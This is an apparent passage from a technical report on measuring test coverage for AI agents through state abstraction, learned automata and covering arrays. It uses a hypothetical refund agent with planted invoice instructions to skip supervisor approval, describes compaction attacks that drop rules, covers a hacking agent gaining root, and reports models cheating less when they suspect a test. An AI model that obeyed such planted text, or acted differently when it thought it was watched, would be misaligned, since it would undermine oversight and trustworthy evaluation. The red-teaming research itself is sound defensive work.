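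### Belief states inside small transformers

The model might already have learned the right features, even if a tester can't guess them. Work on small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, provides some support for this. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

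One of their illustrations repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The process has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who starts partway through doesn't know the position but can work out a probability for each one. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. After each new symbol x, the observer updates the belief state η by the rule:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

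T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the process emits x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The rule gives seven possible belief states for this three-state process. After "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both belief states give a 50% chance of a 0, so a test has to look two symbols ahead to tell them apart. The second symbol is certain to be 0 after "01", but has a one in four chance of being 0 after "10".

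A belief state fixes the probability of every possible future, so two histories that lead to the same belief state are equivalent in the probabilistic sense. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers track belief states by recording a network's activations on every input sequence and fitting a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. On a process with 36 belief states, distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between its next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network distinguished histories that had different futures even when their next-symbol probabilities were the same.

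The match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. For another process, the final layer was enough. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to read an agent's state from its activations, but they have to know which layers to use.

The other process has only three hidden states and three symbols, yet its belief states form a fractal, an infinitely detailed pattern inside a triangle. No finite machine predicts the process perfectly, but an approximate one would do well. The chance of any future event is a weighted average of its chances from the three hidden states, so if two belief states differ by one percentage point, the chances they imply for any future event differ by at most one percentage point. A tester could divide the triangle into small cells and treat each cell as one state, with a known limit on the error.

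*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment that shows why older symbols matter so little in this family of processes. In one network, each step further back in the sequence multiplied a symbol's attention weight (its share in the computation) by about 0.55, so a symbol twenty steps older counted for less than a hundred-thousandth as much. A tester could therefore safely group sequences by their last twenty symbols.

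A planted instruction needn't fade in this way, since one sentence from the start of a long conversation can determine what an agent does at the end. The hidden states of the small processes are also known, while nobody has a list of them for the processes that produce human text. The experiments make it plausible that a language model compresses its history into something that predicts the future, but they don't show that this compressed history is small, or that small changes to it have small effects on safety.

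In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for errors in how models compress context into states. They trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in New York City, where the true state is easy to define as the taxi's location and destination. The models almost always suggested a legal next turn, so by the usual measure they seemed to have learned the map.

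Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests based on Myhill–Nerode equivalence. If two routes lead to the same junction with the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different states, it should accept some continuations after one route but not the other. The models often failed both tests. The researchers also reconstructed maps from the models' behaviour, and these contained streets that don't exist. The models performed badly when forced to take detours.

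The first kind of failure is more worrying for coverage. A tester who covered every junction would have used the correct states of the city, but the model's response at a junction also depended on the route the taxi took to get there. Similarly, the refund agent's four states could be the wrong ones for testing the model even if they describe the shop's rules perfectly.

### Verified, with and without a document

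In 1960, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave an exact condition for safely grouping the states of a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A grouping is lumpable if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. Probabilistic bisimulation extends this condition to systems with inputs and outputs. For each input, all the states in a group must have the same probability of giving each output and moving to each group.

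Consider two versions of state V in the refund agent. In one, the customer has passed the identity check and nothing else has happened. In the other, the agent has also read an invoice with an instruction to skip the supervisor. Suppose the agent responds to a refund request as follows:

| History behind V | "Proposed", moves to P | "Paid", stays in V |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 100% | 0% |
| Planted invoice | 90% | 10% |

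The two histories fail the condition, so merging them into V is a mistake. How far this distorts the results depends on how the tester samples. Suppose a suite makes 100 refund requests in V, and five of them follow the planted invoice. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all 100 runs are clean. If they are, a tester who treats them as 100 draws from one state would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate in V is below 3%, even though an attacker who plants the invoice every time succeeds in 10% of attempts.

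The tester could repair the table by recording whether the agent has read a document, which gives eight states and 48 transitions. But "has read a document" groups ordinary invoices with planted ones, and separating those still groups planted instructions that the model obeys with ones that it ignores. Computer scientists use this kind of repeated splitting, called partition refinement, to find the smallest version of a known machine. They start with a coarse grouping and split any group whose members behave differently until no such group is left.

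The state-splitting procedure stops with a correct result on a known finite machine. With an agent, the tester splits a state only after finding two histories that lead to different behaviour, so the splitting may stop because the grouping is right or because the tester hasn't tried a history that would show it is wrong. Software can do part of this search. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the categories and an algorithm infers states from differences in later behaviour.

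### An attacker looks for the exceptions

Ordinary users might hardly notice a grouping that is wrong for one context in 10,000. A red team has more reason to worry, because attackers look for such contexts. A test suite that draws 1,000 contexts at random from the group has only about a 10% chance of including a bad one. An attacker can keep searching until they find one, then reuse it and share it.

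Sampling estimates the average failure rate within an abstract state, but security depends on the worst case. Testing more contexts makes that estimate more precise without limiting how bad the worst case can be. This is the most serious objection to abstract coverage, and better features only partly address it, because an attacker can still vary whatever α leaves out.

Testers can also search within each abstract state by changing the wording, order and source of the text while keeping α the same. Finding a failure disproves uniformity for that state. If they find none, the evidence for uniformity is about as strong as the search was thorough. It would be reasonable for testers to report separately which abstract states the suite reached and how thoroughly they searched for differences within each one.

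For some rules, designers can enforce uniformity instead of testing for it. Suppose the payment tool rejects every call unless the harness has recorded an approval. Only a supervisor's login can create that record, and the harness deletes it after a payment or an account change. If the code is correct, no text can make the agent pay without approval. All contexts without an approval record are then equivalent under this rule, so the tester can concentrate on the small, deterministic piece of code that manages and checks approvals.

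The guarantee covers only what the harness controls. If the agent writes the summary that the supervisor reads, a planted invoice could still lead the agent to misdescribe the refund. Whether it does again depends on the model and the whole context. A team would benefit from marking which of its forbidden outcomes the harness rules out, because the four-state table is a sound basis for testing those and a much weaker one for the rest.

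### Compaction as an abstraction

Long-running agents already reduce their contexts through compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary as the context approaches its maximum length. If two conversations produce identical summaries, and everything else the agent can reach is the same, the model can't distinguish them afterwards, so their histories become equivalent.

Compaction may delete the wrong information from an agent's context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming and research tasks. The summaries kept information that the agent could have reread from its files but dropped some rules that it couldn't reread. No method, including one that saved the full earlier text to a file, consistently beat the default of letting the model summarise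 its own work.

The title reflects how little ordinary benchmarks do to expose this loss of rules. An agent can finish a programming task without remembering a rule about what it mustn't do, so its task completion score may stay the same as the rules disappear.

A model can also forget a rule that is still in its context, because models make less use of some parts of a long text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from compaction, which removes the rule altogether. It also describes an attack in which someone influences the summary so that the harness drops a legitimate rule. This attack targets the abstraction, so the adversary doesn't have to persuade the model to ignore the rule.

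For the refund agent, a customer can be in state A both before and after compaction, but after compaction the model no longer has the instruction to cancel the refund when the payout account changes. A suite of short conversations would never reach the state after compaction. The remedy is fairly simple because the tester controls the harness and can trigger compaction deliberately. Treating compaction as a seventh input raises the number of transitions from 24 to 28. The tester can also read the summary and check which rules it still contains. A missing rule is a finding even if the agent behaves well in that run.

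### Suspicion of being tested

Whether an agent suspects it is being tested is part of its state, and this is especially hard for a tester to control because the test itself may change it. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than it would with real customers, or just differently.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that help people oversee these models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

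An agent can consider the possibility without believing it, and the figure comes from a single test, but the result still matters for coverage. If suspicion affects behaviour, the refund agent has at least eight states, because each of the original four can occur with or without suspicion. A suite could exercise all 24 transitions in the table but do so almost entirely in the four states with suspicion. If only 4% of runs are free of suspicion, a tester would need about 1,475 runs of one sequence to get 59 without suspicion, the number needed to look for a fault that occurs in 5% of runs.

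Small experiments suggest that suspecting a test can change behaviour, at least in some models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which Claude Fable models tend to cheat. When a line was added at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's dropped only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, testers could almost ignore whether Fable 5.1 thinks it is being tested, but would need to track this for Fable 5.2.

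The direction of the effect isn't safe to assume either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found signals of test awareness inside open-weight models and used them to push one model towards treating a prompt as a test or as real use. On 200 harmful requests, the push changed the attack success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and the model was unexpectedly safer when pushed towards "real use".

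In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers with access to the model's internal activations judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Such an estimate would be more useful for a coverage report than the frequency, because a tester can tolerate suspicion in nearly every run if the agent does the same thing either way.

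Testers can't set suspicion as directly as an approval flag, but they can make scenarios more realistic, replay conversations from real use, or add and remove cues such as peralice's extra line. The last method at least lets them compare behaviour under two levels of suspicion, even if neither is zero.

### A score for state coverage

Suppose a tester has settled on an abstraction in spite of all this. The result still needs a denominator. Bhardwaj proposes a formula for state coverage in AgentAssay:

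C = 1 − exp(−n/λ)

Here n is the number of distinct abstract states that the suite has reached, and λ is the number a tester would expect for that type of agent, which Bhardwaj says testers should determine from experience. The formula replaces a simple fraction, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many states an open-ended agent has. The score rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 100%.

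For the refund agent, the natural value of λ is four. A suite that reaches all four declared states then scores 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. To score 90%, it would have to find more than nine states in an agent that has four. Other values of λ give very different results:

| λ | Two states seen | Four states seen | Twenty states seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 86% | over 99% |
| 4 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
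| 10 | 18% | 33% | 86% |
| 40 | 5% | 10% | 39% |

A suite that visits every declared state can therefore score anywhere from 10% to 86%, depending on the λ the tester picks. For any fixed λ, the formula ranks suites in the same order as a plain count of the states they visit, so the percentage adds nothing to the count except the choice of λ.

The choice of λ can determine whether an agent ships. Bhardwaj takes the geometric mean of state coverage and four other measures, and a person reviews any agent whose overall coverage falls below a chosen minimum. Suppose the minimum is 90%, the other four measures are all 100%, and the test suite has reached all four states. With λ = 4, overall coverage is 91%, and the agent can ship if its tests pass. With λ = 10, the same tests give 80%, and the agent goes to review.

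The right-hand column of the table shows a second problem. Bhardwaj defines a state by the agent's position in its workflow, its variables and a hash of the recent conversation, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. If the tester keeps the hash, twenty rewordings of one attack in state U count as twenty states, and the suite scores 99% with λ = 4 without getting past the identity check. If the tester drops the hash, a planted invoice doesn't change the state unless it changes the workflow position or the variables.

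A tester could report "four of four declared states" and list what the abstraction ignores. For the refund agent, that list would include the content of documents, the order of earlier events, whether compaction has occurred and whether the model has identified the interaction as a possible test. Readers would then know which of these the suite varied within each state and which it did not control.

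## Learning a state model from traces and testing from it

A program can infer an agent's state table from the agent's behaviour, so a tester doesn't have to write one by hand. In active learning, the program chooses the inputs and observes the replies, while in passive learning it analyses existing traces. Both methods assign two histories to the same state when the program can find no difference in what follows them.

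### Active learning with L*

Dana Angluin published the best-known active method, L*, in 1987. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of query L* uses. A membership query sends the system a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. An equivalence query checks whether the current model matches the system. If it doesn't, the query returns a counterexample, an input sequence for which the model and the system give different outputs.

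For the refund agent, a version of L* for machines with outputs would work like this:

1. The program starts a new conversation for each of the six inputs and records the replies.
2. It tries each input followed by each of the six again. After valid identity details, a refund request gets "proposed" instead of "refused", so the program adds a second state. After the other five inputs, the replies are the same as at the start, so those inputs lead back to the first state.
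3. It does the same from each new state. A refund request leads to a third state and a supervisor's approval to a fourth.
4. Every input now leads to a known state, so the program proposes a table with four states.

This takes 126 conversations and produces the same table as the designers'. The program would also propose this table for the faulty agent, in which reading a document after approval leads to a fifth state where an account change no longer cancels the refund. The fifth state gives the same reply as A to any single input, so the program treats the two as one state. A counterexample consisting of a document, an account change and a refund request after approval would reveal the missing state.

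Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a system they can't see inside, so in practice the program runs a conformance suite, such as the W-method's, and uses any failed test as a counterexample. With k = 1, the suite finds the counterexample above. Kruger and colleagues call the time it takes to find counterexamples the bottleneck in applications of active learning.

Smetsers and colleagues also tried getting counterexamples from a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs and keeps those that make the system run new code. On one of their test programs, taken from a software verification competition, four hours of learning with the W-method produced a model with 21 states and reached one of 23 known errors. After a day of fuzzing, learning with the fuzzer's counterexamples took 16 minutes, produced a model with 7,402 states and reached 21 of the errors. A tester who saw only the 21-state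 model would not have known that it was missing more than 7,000 states.

The fuzzer did well because these programs run different code in different states. It would lose most of this advantage on an agent, because a language model runs much the same code whatever its input.

### Extra paths in TLS

Active learning has exposed security flaws in network software. In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used it on nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Their program sent TLS messages in many orders and learned a state machine for each implementation. De Ruiter and Poll then inspected the state machines for paths that the protocol doesn't allow.

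"Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations" reports new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's standard library. In the Java library, one path let a client skip the message that switches on encryption and still send data. A correct server has very few paths from first contact to exchanging data, so the extra one was easy to spot.

TLS suits this method well because it has a small set of message types, a new connection resets the server, and the server normally reacts the same way each time. Agents are harder in all three respects. The choice of inputs also mattered, because ordinary clients send their messages in the right order, and a model learned from recorded web traffic would probably not have contained the faulty path.

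### Merging histories with Alergia

A passive learner can't try unusual inputs and has to make do with the traces it has. Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, turns them into a Markov chain:

1. Arrange the traces in a tree. Each node is a history, each branch is a possible next event, and each branch has a count of the traces that took it.
2. Compare two nodes by how often each event came next.
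3. If the frequencies are close enough, compare the nodes that follow them in the same way.
4. If every comparison passes, merge the two nodes and add up their counts. When no more nodes can merge, convert the counts to probabilities.

Two frequencies are close enough if:

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two nodes, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the event came next. The tester chooses α. A smaller value requires stronger evidence to keep two nodes apart.

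Suppose a tester has 100 traces in which a customer passes the refund agent's identity check and asks for a refund. In 20 of them, the customer had already shared an invoice with a planted instruction to skip the supervisor:

| Next event | No invoice (80 visits) | Planted invoice (20 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund proposed | 80 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Refund paid without approval | 0 (0%) | 2 (10%) |

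With α at 5%, the limit is 46 percentage points. The frequencies differ by ten points, so Alergia merges the two histories if the later events also match. The merged state no longer shows the link to the invoice. It has 98 proposals and two payments, which suggests that any verified customer has a 2% chance of an unapproved payment.

Alergia distinguishes states when the differences are larger. In these traces, a supervisor's approval always comes immediately after a proposal and never immediately after the identity check. The difference is 100 percentage points, so Alergia keeps the two states separate.

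To separate the two histories in the table, the tester would need about 2,075 traces in the same proportions, including 415 with the invoice. Raising α would reduce this number but would also split more states that differ only by chance. With α at 5%, two nodes with seven visits each always pass the comparison because the limit is above 100 percentage points.

### A chain learned from a hacking agent

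ATLAS applies Alergia to HackingBuddyGPT, an AI agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 machines, with a limit of 20 steps per run, and learned a separate chain for each machine.

Commands and their output rarely repeat word for word, so a tree of raw traces would have almost no branches to compare. ATLAS therefore uses a language model to sort the agent's actions and the machine's responses into categories, merge categories with similar meanings, and label every step with an action and a result. In the resulting chain for one machine, when the agent discovered that it could run any command as administrator, it used this ability immediately in only 30% of cases. In the rest, it kept exploring first.

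Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that ATLAS can infer latent states because steps with the same label can belong to different states. This could help with the payout fault. The refund agent replies "change accepted" both before and after a refund has approval, but the next refund request leads straight to a payment only after approval. If every label were a state, the chain would show that a payment sometimes follows an account change. With enough traces, Alergia would find two states and show which one leads to the payment.

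But ATLAS had few traces for finding such differences. One of its chains has 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 steps give an average of at most about seven visits per state. With α at 5%, this would rarely be enough to separate two steps with the same label, so most of the 57 states may be separate only because their labels differ. The paper doesn't report whether the chains predict new runs.

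The inferred states seem to contain useful information. A small language model, Ministral 14B, gained administrator rights in one of 60 runs by itself and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one command at a time. The program also discouraged repetition and supplied commands from the original runs, so the inferred states may account for only part of the improvement.

### Machines that remember one action

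*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule, in which the state is the kind of event that happened last, such as a search or a message from the user. For 12 public datasets, this gave machines with 7 to 43 states, one for each kind of event and one for the start. On average, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of a new trace.

The researchers also tested whether the machines help a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, predict the next event. They compared them with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that extracts common workflows from successful runs. These are the results for six of the datasets, with the number of states that Alergia found in the same traces:

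| Dataset | States | States with Alergia | Correct predictions with the machine | Correct predictions with Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 149 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| tau2-bench airline | 18 | 23 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| tau2-bench retail | 19 | 25 | 65.1% | 52.9% |
| tau2-bench telecom | 43 | 75 | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| ATBench (agent safety) | 15 | 15 | 62.5% | 47.8% |
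| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27 | 31 | 70.7% | 55.0% |

The retail result is slightly flattering because the researchers used that dataset to choose how to present the machine to the model.

Alergia's 149 states for WebArena suggest that events before the last one affect what happens next. But the extra states didn't help predict whether a run would fail. The simpler machines did better on eight of nine datasets, which Cho and colleagues attribute to their having more observations per state.

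In tests of failure prediction, a randomly chosen failed run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time for telecom, 89% for ATBench and 80% for SWE-agent, a dataset of software repairs. The scores also used information such as message lengths and error rates. A simple monitor for stopping SWE-agent runs early had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed failures, of 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

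A single state machine built from the customer-service traces of four language models fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and harness shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. It is also a reason not to rely on such machines for red teaming. A tester who covers every transition in a shared machine learns little about how the models differ, and two models that call the same tools in the same order may respond very differently to an attack.

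### Does the state contain enough history?

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If this Markov property doesn't hold, a test can reach the right state through a history that makes the fault impossible. Three systems choose their states more directly than Alergia does, with little evidence that those states have the Markov property.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) converts an agent's inputs and outputs into formal events while the agent runs, to estimate the probability of failure. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, people have to define this abstraction by hand. A follow-up, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), builds the states from traces instead.

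In *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), experts choose a set of yes-or-no conditions, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the conditions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The system learns a chain over these states from 30 traces per task and warns the robot's language model when the estimated chance of staying safe is too low. These warnings reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 14.1%, but task completion also fell from 59.4% to 47.7%.

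Wang and Wei calculate that a formal guarantee for the household chains would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The guarantee would cover only errors in the estimated probabilities, not errors from leaving relevant history out of the states. They name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results but report no test of it.

TraceToChain (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable*), which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call Trace2Chain, groups similar steps into clusters and treats each cluster as a state. It then tests the resulting chain by checking whether it predicts how long successful runs take, and whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve the fit. On 15 sets of artificial traces where the previous state mattered, the second check detected this dependence in all 15 and the timing check in none.

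All the traces in these experiments were synthetic, and Tran-Truong and Le say the results don't prove that real agents' traces have the Markov property. The second check can also miss rare effects, because it penalises a chain for each extra estimated probability. With five states, making the next state depend on the previous state as well as the current one adds 120 probabilities, so it must improve the log-likelihood by more than 120 to outweigh the penalty. The two payments after the planted invoice would improve it by only about three.

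Cho and colleagues measured the average uncertainty about an agent's next event in real traces. On SWE-agent, it was 1.07 bits for a predictor that used only the last event and 0.69 bits for one that used up to the last seven. On ATBench, the figures were closer, at 1.24 and 1.18 bits. The predictors also differed in other ways, but the last event is probably not enough to serve as the state for SWE-agent.

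### From a learned chain to a test suite

To build a test suite from a learned chain, a tester could make every transition a test obligation and find the most probable route to each one. The tester would then turn the events on that route into actual messages, documents and tool results, and run the test until the trace shows the transition or the budget runs out.

Chains like those in ATLAS mix the agent's actions with events in its environment, so a tester can't always tell what to send. For example, a tester can plant a document but can't make the agent search for a file. IoAlergia, a variant of Alergia, keeps inputs and outputs separate, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention it as a possible extension.

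A bad merge causes a worse problem, because it can produce a test that never exposes the fault. In the earlier example, the learned chain has a 2% transition from "verified" to "paid without approval". The most probable route to it is to pass the identity check and ask for a refund, with no invoice, but the fault can't occur without the invoice. If the 2% rate were true, 149 runs of this test would produce at least one unapproved payment with 95% probability, so 149 clean runs would suggest that the transition isn't real. After those runs, the tester should instead look at the original two traces and find the invoice.

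Rare branches may never get into the chain at all. Cho and colleagues also drop any transition that they saw only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. The table shows how often this would happen to a branch that occurs at most once per run:

| Branch occurs in | Absent from 20 runs | Seen at most once in 20 runs | Seen at most once in 693 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 12% | 39% | under 0.1% |
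| 5% of runs | 36% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 1% of runs | 82% | 98% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% of runs | 98% | over 99% | 85% |

Dropping rare transitions makes sense for predicting ordinary behaviour, since many are one-off digressions, but a transition that happened only once may be the most interesting one for a red team.

*ProbGuard* takes the opposite approach and adds one imaginary observation of every transition that its experts consider possible. If the agent has left a state 30 times and eight next states are possible, a next state that was never observed gets a probability of 1/38, or 2.6%. This keeps the transition on the tester's list, but the number comes from the formula and is not evidence of how the agent behaves, and the list still omits any transition the experts didn't think of.

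### Full coverage of the wrong model

The main objection to this kind of coverage is that it is circular. The traces determine the obligations, so a suite can reach full coverage by repeating what the agent has already done. Suppose every recorded conversation with the refund agent follows the usual route of identity check, refund request, approval and payment. The learned model then has four states and four transitions. One conversation covers all of it but only four of the 24 transitions in the designers' table.

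More traces help only if they contain the behaviour in question. Cho and colleagues calculate how many are enough to see all r transitions with probability 1 − δ, if each appears in at least a fraction p of traces:

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

If each of SWE-agent's 51 transitions has at least a 1% chance of appearing in a trace (p = 1%), 693 traces are enough to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5% (δ = 5%). If p is 0.1%, about 6,900 traces are needed for the same guarantee. A transition that only an attack can trigger has p = 0 in ordinary traces, so collecting more of them will never reveal it.

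A narrow set of traces also inflates the percentage. If a team records more varied conversations and the model grows from four transitions to ten, the coverage of a suite that exercised the original four drops from 100% to 40%, although its tests haven't changed. A coverage figure for a learned model therefore means little unless the team also reports which traces the model came from.

A model of ordinary behaviour can still help a red team notice when an attack has made the agent do something new. The machines Cho and colleagues built rejected at least 99.9% of traces with the events in random order, but only 61% to 98% of traces with a single event deleted, depending on the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that an adversarial trace can pass if each event follows the previous one in a familiar way. For example, an attacker who gets the refund agent to pay the wrong account through the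 usual sequence of tool calls would leave a trace that looks normal.

### Alternating between learning and testing

Testers can answer the circularity objection by learning a model, using it to design attacks, and learning it again with the resulting traces added, so that it no longer depends only on ordinary conversations. If an attack reaches a new state, the next round can explore what the agent does from there.

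This works only if the traces keep the relevant details. If the language model that labels the steps puts planted invoices and ordinary ones in the same category, Alergia can separate them only by other differences in the traces. A red team knows which documents it planted, so it could give each attack technique its own label, but the traces would still not include techniques that nobody has tried.

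L* already alternates between learning and testing, and the refund agent gives an idea of how many messages this takes. Learning the four-state table takes 126 conversations and checking it with the k = 1 suite takes another 126, for a total of 1,026 messages. If each conversation needs 59 runs to look for faults that appear 5% of the time, the total rises to about 60,500 messages, which take a week at ten seconds per reply if the conversations run one at a time. Splitting documents into ten kinds raises the number of conversations from 252 to 1,710 before any repeats, and each counterexample starts another round of learning and testing.

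Larger systems need many rounds. In the competition programs that Smetsers and colleagues studied, learning one model with 854 states went through 550 successive versions of the model and took more than 18 hours. Another model, with 7,402 states, took 458,763 queries. At a minute per query, an agent would take about 319 days to answer them one by one. Running conversations in parallel would take less time but wouldn't cost less.

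Ordinary L* also assumes that the system always gives the same reply to the same history. In 2019, Martin Tappler and colleagues extended it to systems with random outputs. Their version repeats queries to estimate probabilities, so it can miss rare behaviour, as any sampling method can.

Adding red-team traces to a passive learner takes less work, because the team can reuse attacks it already planned to run. It gives no guarantee, but it would show whether new attacks are still reaching new states or only repeating known paths.

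None of ATLAS, *ProbGuard*, TraceToChain and the work of Cho and colleagues uses an agent's learned model to generate adversarial tests for that agent. ATLAS did use its chains to guide attacks, but the agent was the attacker and the targets were Linux machines. Lin and colleagues come closer by mining workflow graphs to test the boundaries of conversational agents. There is no well-known example of a team repeatedly learning a state model of an agent, using it to attack the agent and updating the model from the results.

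## Covering history features and internal activations

A model learned from traces contains only recorded behaviour, and nobody can list an agent's latent states in advance. Testers can instead cover something they can list or measure, and hope that it varies with the latent state. They could use features of the agent's history, such as whether it has read an outside document, or the agent's activations, which are the numbers its neural network computes while reading the context.

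### Ten features in six tests

Suppose a red team chooses ten yes-or-no features of the refund agent's history, which have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Looking for a fault that appears in 5% of runs takes 59 runs per combination, so testing a single attack on all of them would take 60,416 runs.

A suite has t-way coverage if, for every choice of t features, it includes every combination of their values. A covering array is a table of tests that achieves this. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of yes and no, so there are 180 obligations for t = 2. A single test meets 45 of them, and six tests can meet them all:

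| History feature | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Refund approved | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Outside document read | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Context compacted | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Earlier request refused | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Memory from another session | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
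| Long context | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tool error | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Earlier identity check failed | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hint that the run is a test | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The array follows a recipe from *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). Test 1 has none of the features, and each feature is present in a different set of three of the other five tests. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of features appears together in some test. No two sets are the same, so each feature in a pair also appears without the other.

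Higher values of t need more tests, but far fewer than 1,024:

| t | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 107 to 116 |

These figures come from the tables in Lawrence and colleagues, except for 107, which is a newer lower bound for nine features. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) cites this bound, which also applies to ten features because they can't need fewer tests than nine. The number of tests grows slowly as a tester adds features. For pairs, ten tests are enough for 100 features, by the exact formula.

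The six tests cover 660 of the 960 three-way combinations. They would miss a fault that appears only when the agent has read a document, the harness has compacted the context and a refund has been approved, because no test includes all three conditions.

Test 5 has a more basic problem because it requires an approved refund for an unverified customer, which the refund table rules out. A tester can fix this by replacing the first two features with the agent's declared state, which has four values. Together with the other eight features, this still gives 1,024 combinations, but covering every pair of values takes eight tests. The suite then reaches each declared state both with and without each of the other eight features, such as a document or a compaction.

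### How many conditions a failure needs

The case for testing only small combinations rests largely on Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). They counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among recalls of medical devices, 109 of 342 reports had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on planning software for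 NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, detecting over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST (2016) reported that neither its researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six parameters. If the same held for the refund agent, 116 tests would include the conditions for every fault that depends on these ten features. Running each test 59 times would take 6,844 runs.

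The rule may well fail against an attacker. The studies mostly counted failures that people had noticed and could explain. If a failure needs eight independent conditions that each hold in 10% of sessions, ordinary users will trigger it about once in 100 million sessions. It would probably never appear in a bug database, but an attacker can set up all eight conditions deliberately.

The percentages are also a better measure of reliability than of security. Detecting 97% of flaws is excellent for a product's reliability, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining 3%.

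The most serious difficulty is that the argument requires each variable to have a small set of values, as Kuhn and colleagues state. Outside documents can vary without limit, so a covering array can guarantee that some test combines a document with an approved refund, but not that the agent would follow the document's instructions.

### Interactions in language models

Covering pairs would still improve on changing one feature at a time, which would have missed the unsafe choices in *History Anchors* that occurred only with both an added sentence and past unsafe actions.

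Other experiments suggest that covering pairs is sometimes not enough. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of instruction, about output format, persona and task urgency. Some were harmless or even helpful alone, but the combination made the code much worse.

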